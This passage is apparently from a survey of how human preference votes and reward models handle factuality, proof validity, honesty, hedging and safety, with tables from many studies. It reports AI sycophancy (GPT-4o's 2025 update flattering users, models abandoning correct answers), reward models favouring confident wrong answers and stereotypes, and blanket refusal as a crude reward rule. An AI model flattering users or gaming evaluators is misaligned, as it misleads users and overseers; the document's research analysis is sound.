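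It is less clear that training on preferences makes a language model's own answers more accurate. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested this by training seven models with direct preference optimisation on pairs from the Skywork collection, which people and language models had labelled. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any answer scoring below 5 as a hallucination.

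| Model | Before training | After standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |

Hallucinations became more common in five models and less common in two, and the average stayed at 22%. The two that improved had the highest rates to begin with. We would expect this pattern if training on preference data mostly reduces glaring errors and has little effect on subtle ones, but seven models are too few to establish this explanation.

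Chaduvula and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to label whether each answer in the training pairs was factual. They swapped the winner and the loser where only the preferred answer contained a hallucination, and gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. They also added answers with inserted errors. All seven models trained this way hallucinated less than they did after standard training, and six hallucinated less than they did before any preference training. Because the same model labelled the training data and graded the results, some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with that model's labels rather than greater accuracy. A reward built on fact-checking also doesn't necessarily measure accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several such rewards favoured length, format or brevity instead.

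## Logical validity

Annotators can judge the validity of an argument from the text alone if they have the time and skill to follow each step. An annotator who lacks either can still compare the conclusion with a known answer or judge how well the argument reads, but an invalid argument can reach the correct answer and read well.

### A right answer reached by a wrong step

Suppose a prompt asks for the solution of √(x + 6) = x, and one answer reads as follows.

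1. Square both sides, which gives x + 6 = x².
2. Rearrange this as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x is 3 or −2.
3. Squaring can introduce a false solution, which is always the smaller one, so discard −2.
4. The solution is x = 3.

The result is right, and squaring can introduce false solutions, but they aren't always the smaller ones. For √(x + 7) = 5 − x, the same method gives 2 and 9, and 9 is false. The valid way to finish is to substitute 3 and −2 into the original equation, where only 3 works.

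Annotators might compare this answer with one that does test both numbers. Both pass a check of the final answer, but the first fails a check of each step at step 3. The vote could go either way, because annotators who look only at the results see a tie and have to choose on other grounds. If 10% of annotators follow the steps and choose the valid answer, and the rest choose the invalid one 60% of the time because it is shorter and sounds more confident, the valid answer gets 46% of the votes.

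A valid argument can also lead to a wrong result. For example, an answer might miscopy the equation as √(x + 12) = x, solve that correctly, and get 4, which is wrong for the original equation. Most gold labels for mathematics and code, including the mathematics labels in RewardBench 2, record only whether the result is right, so they are an imperfect guide to validity.

### Votes on code and mathematics

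The clearest comparison of human choices with gold labels is for code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 660 pairs of short programs in which one program was correct and the other failed a test. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Their majority verdict matched the tests 84.9% of the time, counting a tie as half right. The paper's figures imply that the verdict favored the correct program in 75.5% of pairs and the wrong one in 5.7%, and was a tie in the other 18.8%.

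These conditions are close to a best case. The developers spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each pair and could test the programs by hand. They also seem to have judged correctness specifically, whereas an ordinary voter weighs it against other qualities. Even so, they failed to resolve some pairs, and because they reported high or very high confidence throughout, their confidence was little help in identifying those pairs.

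Most programs that chatbots write are hard to judge by reading. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where visitors can run both programs before they vote. The researchers asked 15 language models to predict 4,731 of these votes, and 13 did better when they also saw the programs' output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with ties as a third option. The votes therefore reflect something about how the programs behave, but that could be how a web page looks or whether it works, and nobody checked the programs against gold labels.

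People who vote on code also care about more than correctness. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' coding ratings on a public voting site with two automatic measures: how well their code did on unit tests, and how well it followed instructions about things such as style and documentation. The two measures combined tracked the ratings better than either did alone. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show what decided any single vote.

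The evidence on mathematics is weaker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,564 votes on mathematics prompts but had no gold labels for the answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowds are unreliable on hard mathematics and code, but it didn't test any people. The reward models in *DualEval* predicted votes on mathematics much better than votes on general prompts. This could be because voters chose correct answers or because they shared a taste for a certain kind of solution.

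Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, and JudgeBench both test whether reward models score right answers above wrong ones. Each pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same language model, so the two tend to be similar in style. Four reward models appear in both papers. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Mathematics, PPE | Mathematics, JudgeBench | Code, PPE | Code, JudgeBench |
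|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 83.9% | 59% | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 76.8% | 52% | 50.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 66.1% | 58% | 50.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 71.4% | 44% | 50.0% |

JudgeBench has only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 code pairs, but both benchmarks show that these reward models can often recognise a right answer in mathematics and can hardly recognise a correct program. Length may be part of the reason. A baseline in PPE that appears to favour longer answers was right 50% of the time on mathematics but only 31% on code, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. A reward model with the usual bias towards longer answers would do badly on code. Llama-3-OffsetBias, whose developers designed its training data to counter such biases, scored 74% on code, the best result in the comparison.

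### What happens when the question is missing

A reward model could score right answers in mathematics above wrong ones without assessing the argument, for instance if wrong solutions tend to be less orderly. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, changed parts of the input to see what the scores depend on. The four reward models they tested were trained on labels that recorded whether solutions or steps were correct, not on human votes, so votes can't have caused any weakness the study found. The study also can't show how much worse a reward model trained on votes might be.

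The researchers generated 32 solutions to each question, scored them, and scored them again after making one of several changes. Removing the question changed the scores only slightly. Attaching a question from a different problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on simple word problems. In a separate comparison, removing the question also had less effect than removing half of the solution, and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

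They then used the scores to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. In the first results column, a Skywork reward model chose among 16 solutions from a 7B mathematics model. In the second, a Llama reward model that scores whole solutions chose among 8 from a much weaker 1B model.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
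|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The drop from 66.5% to 66.1% is small, but selection had added only 2.1 points. With the Llama reward model, selection added 10.4 points, and removing the question eliminated 3.0 of them.

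Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence and do not really understand the problem. But a solution often restates its problem. The first step of the earlier example contains the whole equation, so a mathematics teacher could mark that solution without seeing the question. If someone changed the 6 in the question to 12, the same solution would be wrong and the teacher would mark it down. A reward model's scores should therefore change a lot when the numbers in the question change. If someone attached an unrelated question, every solution would be wrong and the teacher would have no good reason to prefer any of them. That fits the Llama result, where selection with the wrong questions did no better than no selection.

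If this interpretation is right, removing the question should do harm mainly when a solution misstates the problem, like the one that solved √(x + 12) = x. A weak language model probably misstates problems more often than a strong one, which may be why the loss was larger in the second column. Xu and colleagues could have tested this explanation by also removing the restatement from the solutions.

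They also didn't insert an invalid step into an otherwise unchanged solution, so their results don't show whether the reward models would have caught step 3. Work on process reward models, which score each step of a solution, comes closer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two of them. Both correctly ignored changes of style, but one caught some invented reasoning and failed to penalise solutions attached to the wrong question, while the other did the reverse. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found that changing the structure of solutions while keeping their final answers could inflate the scores, with an inflation rate of 47.6% for the most vulnerable of five models. Success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), process reward models generally scored below 30% at finding the faulty step in logical and scientific reasoning, much lower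 than on a similar test in mathematics.

### Correct proofs against altered ones

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it can supply gold labels for validity itself. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used Lean to build 250 pairs of proofs from competition problems. Each pair has a correct proof and a proof with one of five kinds of fault, with 50 pairs for each kind.

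- **Minimal change:** a correct proof with one small alteration, such as the wrong variable or assumption.
- **Justification:** a failed proof with added comments explaining why it is right.
- **Python:** Python code in place of a Lean proof. The code may even compute the right answer.
- **Forced mistake:** a proof with an error typical of language models, such as misapplying a known result.
- **Verbose:** a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

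Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the alterations. The researchers submitted every answer except the Python ones to Lean, which accepted all the correct proofs and rejected all the faulty ones.

The next table shows how often four language models chose the correct proof. A choice counts only if the model makes it with the proofs in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Selene and CompassJudger are judges, language models trained on preference data to compare answers.

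| Fault | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Justification | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% |
| Python | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% |
| Forced mistake | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% |
| Verbose | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% |

The judges were nearly perfect on the Python pairs, but those only require noticing that an answer is in the wrong language. On the other four kinds of pairs, Selene averaged 31.5% and CompassJudger 19%, close to or below chance, while Claude averaged 52%.

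The models also failed in different ways. CompassJudger gave the same verdict in both orders on 76.0% of all pairs but was right on only 35.2%, so it consistently preferred the faulty proof in about 41% of pairs. Claude did so in about 5%, and most of its failures came from changing its choice when the order changed. As with annotators' mistakes, systematic errors like CompassJudger's do more harm in training than random ones.

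Skill at writing proofs didn't help much. The best model specialising in Lean theorem proving scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. One of these specialised models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof.

Claude's lead is hard to interpret because Claude also wrote the faulty proofs, which might have made them easier or harder for it to recognise. Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written the answers, but only 44.8% when it had written them itself. However, those mistakes were natural, whereas the Lean errors were deliberate. More recent models may also do much better.

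### Reward models that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without writing out any reasoning first. To penalise step 3 in the earlier example, it would have to detect the false rule without writing out a check. A model that can write first could try the rule on a second equation and find that it fails. Some newer reward models write before they score. *IRPM* (2026), for example, describes one that writes a critique of a single answer and then rates it.

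JudgeBench suggests that reasoning can help a great deal, at least for language models acting as judges. The judges below were all given the same prompt, with instructions to work out their own answer before comparing the two given answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It got credit if it chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

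| Judge | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 100% |

The gain on code is especially large. GPT-4o could solve 73.8% of the coding problems itself but judged a smaller share of the pairs correctly, so it wasn't fully using its coding ability when judging. The comparison between o3-mini's two settings is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the model is the same in both.

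A judge of this kind doesn't need to have learned validity from votes, because it can work through the problem and then prefer the answer that holds up. Being good at this doesn't make it good at predicting what people choose. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports results for seven recent judges, which scored 71% to 94% on JudgeBench, apparently on its questions about academic knowledge, but only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, a collection of human votes on expert-level prompts. Kimi-K3 scored highest on JudgeBench and lowest on Arena-Expert.

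## Honesty

Unlike logical validity, honesty usually can't be judged from the text alone. Someone who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken if they believe it and lying if they know the capital is Canberra. The annotator sees the same words in both cases and has no reason to vote differently. A reward model given only those words has to score both cases the same.

Votes reward answers that annotators accept, whether or not the model believes them. A language model's "belief" here means roughly the answer it would give if nothing in the prompt favoured another one. Suppose a model's beliefs are right on about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. An annotator who can't look anything up is right on about 70% and votes for whichever answer matches their own opinion. If the two make errors independently, the model contradicts the annotator on 34% of the questions when it answers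 honestly, and it is right in about four-fifths of those cases. If it always gave the annotator's answer instead, it would win every vote, but it would be right only 70% of the time and would assert something it doesn't believe on 34% of the questions.

A score labeled "honesty" may measure something else. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for grading honesty by whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. A confident mistake gets the lowest score even if it is sincere, and a model would score well if it stated a truth it believed to be false.

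### What a vote can still carry

Annotators can detect some dishonesty from the text alone. If a chatbot says that it phoned a restaurant to check the opening hours, an annotator who knows that it can't make calls can vote against that answer without knowing what the model believed. Annotators can also see whether an answer admits uncertainty and whether it contradicts an earlier one.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model contradicting itself. Asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, GPT-4 correctly said China. When the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Anyone reading the whole conversation can see the reversal, but they must know the right answer to tell whether the model was giving in or correcting itself.

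### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is easier to measure than most other kinds of dishonesty, because researchers can change what the user says and see whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants of the time this way. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made.

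The study then examined whether human votes could be responsible. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression trained on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

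Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They scored answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2. This reward model was trained on human votes on helpfulness and AI judgements on harmlessness. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

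This was a hard test because a related reward model had picked the agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The hardest misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of knowledge. Crowd workers without internet access, judging the same kind of pairs, tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users being corrected, which should have made it easier to be impartial.

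The reward model's errors also affected which answers it selected. For each of the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers. A perfect judge of truth would have had to select a sycophantic answer for about 25% of these misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model selected one for about 75%. So for about half of the misconceptions, a sycophantic answer scored higher than an available truthful one. But votes weren't the only cause of sycophancy, because the language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

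Newer work separates agreement with correct claims from agreement with wrong ones, since confirming a correct claim isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched people's labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

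| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small partly because the two answers often agreed with the user equally. When one answer agreed more, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

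Even if the votes show only a weak preference for agreement, RLHF can amplify it. If a reward model attributed the whole 59% preference to agreement, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 1,200. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with false ones.

The largest gap in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, while the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF only acted as users. People may well be more lenient when the mistaken claim is their own, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so users may not notice that they are voting for sycophancy.

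AI judges don't reliably avoid rewarding sycophancy, even with written principles to follow. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three language models rank answers according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward to each model's rankings, using a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B.

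Gaebler and colleagues couldn't score sycophancy from the answer alone, because the model might have given the same answer if the user hadn't stated an opinion. So they compared each answer with new ones the model gave when the prompt left that opinion out. An ordinary pairwise comparison doesn't include answers to this second prompt.

### Why hedges lose votes

A model is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be right about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many answers, but an annotator compares only two. Within a single pair, a hedge is mainly a sign that the answer may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. The hedged and unhedged answers were to different questions, so the gap may be smaller between two answers to the same question. Still, an annotator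 who can't check the facts and wants the right answer has a good reason to choose the unhedged one, so hedging can lose votes because it is informative.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) compared hedged, plain and emphatically certain texts in four preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Plain texts also won 9% more often than emphatic ones, so annotators seem to dislike doubt rather than like certainty.

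A reward model trained on these datasets had a similar bias. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so that only the wording could affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Readers treat plain wording as a sign of confidence, though. In an experiment with 25 people and difficult questions about capitals, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that has learned to leave out its hedges will therefore sound confident even without emphatic wording. According to *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

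Reward models also favour answers with high numerical confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports this preference in every reward model it tested, though to different degrees.

### Five reward models and a correction

More recent reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases and tried to remove those biases without retraining. One model, called DeBERTa in the table below, was the older one that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The other four were strong recent models, including the Skywork model that ranked first in Malik and colleagues' results.

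To test length bias, the researchers paired wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with right ones, first at a similar length and then at more than twice the length. To test overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer and measured how much less often it scored higher than a wrong one, averaged over four sets of questions. To test sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so a failure to identify the right answer couldn't explain agreement with the user.

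| Reward model | Prefers right answer, similar length | Prefers right answer, long version | Accuracy lost to a hedge | Prefers user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

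DeBERTa scored long answers higher, but the newer models scored them lower. Their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The hedge lowered scores by an average of 22.6 points. On average, all five models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, even though hedging should help when an answer is wrong. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged wrong answer higher 99.3% of the time.

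The correction changes the activations just before the reward model computes its score. To correct for hedging, the researchers average the activations for hedged answers and for otherwise identical plain ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove some or all of that direction from the activations h of any new answer:

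corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how strongly the answer's activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1, hedging can no longer affect the score through that direction.

For hedges, the correction cut the average loss of accuracy from between 9 and 31 points to less than 2, and DeBERTa slightly favoured hedged answers afterwards. The corrected models mostly preferred plain answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, so the correction didn't simply make them favour hedging. A similar correction for length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and reduced this bias in some models.

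The correction is less reliable for stated confidence. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the level that scored highest and whether the reward model had chosen the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias.

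The method failed for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made AllenAI-Llama-8B less likely to accept wrong suggestions on a general-knowledge test, from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the user was right and the reward model had been wrong, it accepted the suggestion only 37.2% of the time, down from 82.6%. On grade-school mathematics, it became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one look similar in the activations, so removing one tends to remove the other.

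Fein and colleagues also found no simple remedy for another bias, in which scores depend on how much an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.37 in one case.

Applying the corrections for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the length correction to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it isn't clear whether the hedging correction would produce a better calibrated chatbot.

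### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of sycophancy involved feedback other than pairwise preferences. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

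OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the post describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

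The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier post, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

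Flattery is probably more of a problem in thumbs ratings than in paid pairwise comparisons. A paid annotator follows instructions and compares two answers, usually to someone else's prompt. A user who clicks a thumb has usually seen only one answer, which may be about their own idea or quarrel, and has no franker answer to compare it with. Thumbs ratings also come only from users who choose to leave them. The OpenAI episode is therefore weak evidence about paid comparisons. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal consisted of, but that signal had been restraining sycophancy and could have included such comparisons.

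### Telling annotators to reward admitted ignorance

If annotators by default mark down answers that express doubt, a developer can instruct them not to. OpenAI told the contractors for InstructGPT to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect that the instruction led contractors to reward hedging, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

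In another answer, the model hedged but did not question a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and noted that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

When prompted to say "I have no comment" if it was unsure, InstructGPT tended to give uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and it did this better than GPT-3. The paper doesn't test how much of this came from the instruction to contractors, and its evidence of excessive hedging is anecdotal. The effect also doesn't seem to be general, since Zhou and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF, expressed certainty more often than doubt.

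More detailed instructions to annotators can improve how a model expresses uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) asks annotators to judge whether expressions of uncertainty are varied, natural, helpful and appropriate to the context. But annotators can judge most of these qualities without knowing how often the model is right, which they would need to know to judge its calibration.

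*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) replaces pairwise human votes with a check against known answers. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value r, which the developer chooses, for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1 by answering, so "I don't know" is the better response whenever p is below (1 + r)/2. That threshold is 50% when r is 0 and 70% when r is 0.4. When the model does answer, it gets the highest average reward by giving the answer it estimates is most likely to be true, regardless of what the user or an annotator would like to hear.

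## Safety

Readers can often see whether an answer is safe. A refusal usually begins in the first sentence, and insults and step-by-step instructions for making a bomb are easy to recognize. In the checking model, c is close to 1 for such answers, because nobody has to look anything up. Reward models detect these differences too. The top model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 96.7 on safety. In *Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), five other strong reward models scored the safe answer higher on 84–92% of 1,183 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

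A reward model can get a high score with a crude rule, though, such as favouring every refusal. To expose this, a test needs both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because the rule fails only on the harmless ones. Four of the five models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study did worst on discrimination, perhaps because a prejudiced answer can be polite and well written.

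### Harm that the text doesn't show

The same answer can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. A list of objects that people use to harm themselves could help a nurse make a ward safer, or it could put a patient at risk. An annotator who doesn't know who is asking has to imagine a typical user and vote accordingly.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. Raters disagreed about some prompts, including a question about self-harm methods in the academic literature.

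Ratings were higher for prompts that involved immediate, tangible dangers such as self-harm, crime and harm to children. With other features equal, they were lower for prompts that involved psychological or social harm. The lower ratings may be accurate, since those harms may have been milder in these prompts. But if annotators weigh harms the same way when they compare answers, a reward model will learn more about physical injury than about, for example, advice that gradually cuts someone off from their friends.

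Harm can also depend on several answers together. Suppose someone asks, in three separate conversations, how to work out where a photo was taken, when a certain office closes, and how to fit a tracker to a van. Each answer has ordinary uses, but together they could help a stalker. Separate scores can't penalise the combination without also penalising answers that are harmless on their own. Even an expert annotator couldn't record the problem in a vote on one pair.

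Stereotypes can do this kind of cumulative harm. One story about a female nurse is unremarkable, but a chatbot that makes almost every nurse a woman reinforces a stereotype. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for stereotypical preferences with StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each have a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. The table shows their results for Skywork-8B, one of the five models, converted to percentages.

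| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Model prefers the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Occupation | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite preferences cancel out. All five models favoured gender stereotypes to some degree. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 clearly did so and none clearly favoured the reverse. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them towards a particular group's preferences didn't solve the problem.

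It isn't clear how much of this comes from human votes. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's data, a reward model's base model family was a better predictor of stereotype avoidance than its benchmark rank. The results also depend on the test. ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, but almost none on WinoGender, which changes only the gendered words in sentences about people at work.

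The model InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which suggested that it avoided stereotypes at the expense of relevance. But when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it favoured the relevant sentence about 87% of the time. The original result may therefore reflect the format of the test more than a real trade-off.

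### The same danger in other words

Technical language can make a dangerous request look routine. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PluriHarms data for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

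Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a preference made up on the spot in response to surface wording. A simpler explanation is that the person didn't know what boron does in a reactor and thought the second request was an engineering exercise. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but they show that people can miss a danger that is fully described in the text.

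Reward models are also sensitive to wording. Zang, Wei and colleagues (*Reward Auditor*, 2026) tested 26 of them, including some language models acting as judges, on pairs with known right answers. They made ten kinds of change that should not affect the verdict. Five were changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, extra spaces or a random web link. The other five were changes to the answers, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding headings or translating the text.

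For each pair, the researchers calculated the Bradley-Terry probability that the right answer wins, before and after the change. They then divided the average drop in probability by its standard deviation and tested whether the drop could be due to chance. Judgements on mathematics and code were robust. Safety judgements were much more fragile, both on requests that a chatbot should refuse and on those it should answer, and translation was a particular weakness. Reward models that assigned lower probabilities to correct refusals when the prompt changed also tended to assign them lower probabilities when the answers changed (a correlation of 0.90 across models).

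Confidence in the safe answer can drop without changing which answer scores higher. If the safe answer's probability falls from 95% to 80%, best-of-N sampling would still choose it over the unsafe one. But the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.4, so a smaller bonus for length or formatting would put the unsafe answer ahead.

Zang and colleagues found that this loss of confidence predicted problems in training. They used ten reward models for reinforcement learning, with and without altered prompts and answers. The models that had lost more confidence in the earlier tests produced worse results in the altered setting (a correlation of −0.88), while changes in accuracy predicted little. However, the experiment used general conversation, not safety prompts. They also chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation.

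### Votes for and against refusing

Datasets differ in whether they favor refusals, even when everyone can see that an answer is a refusal. Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered an answer's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points.

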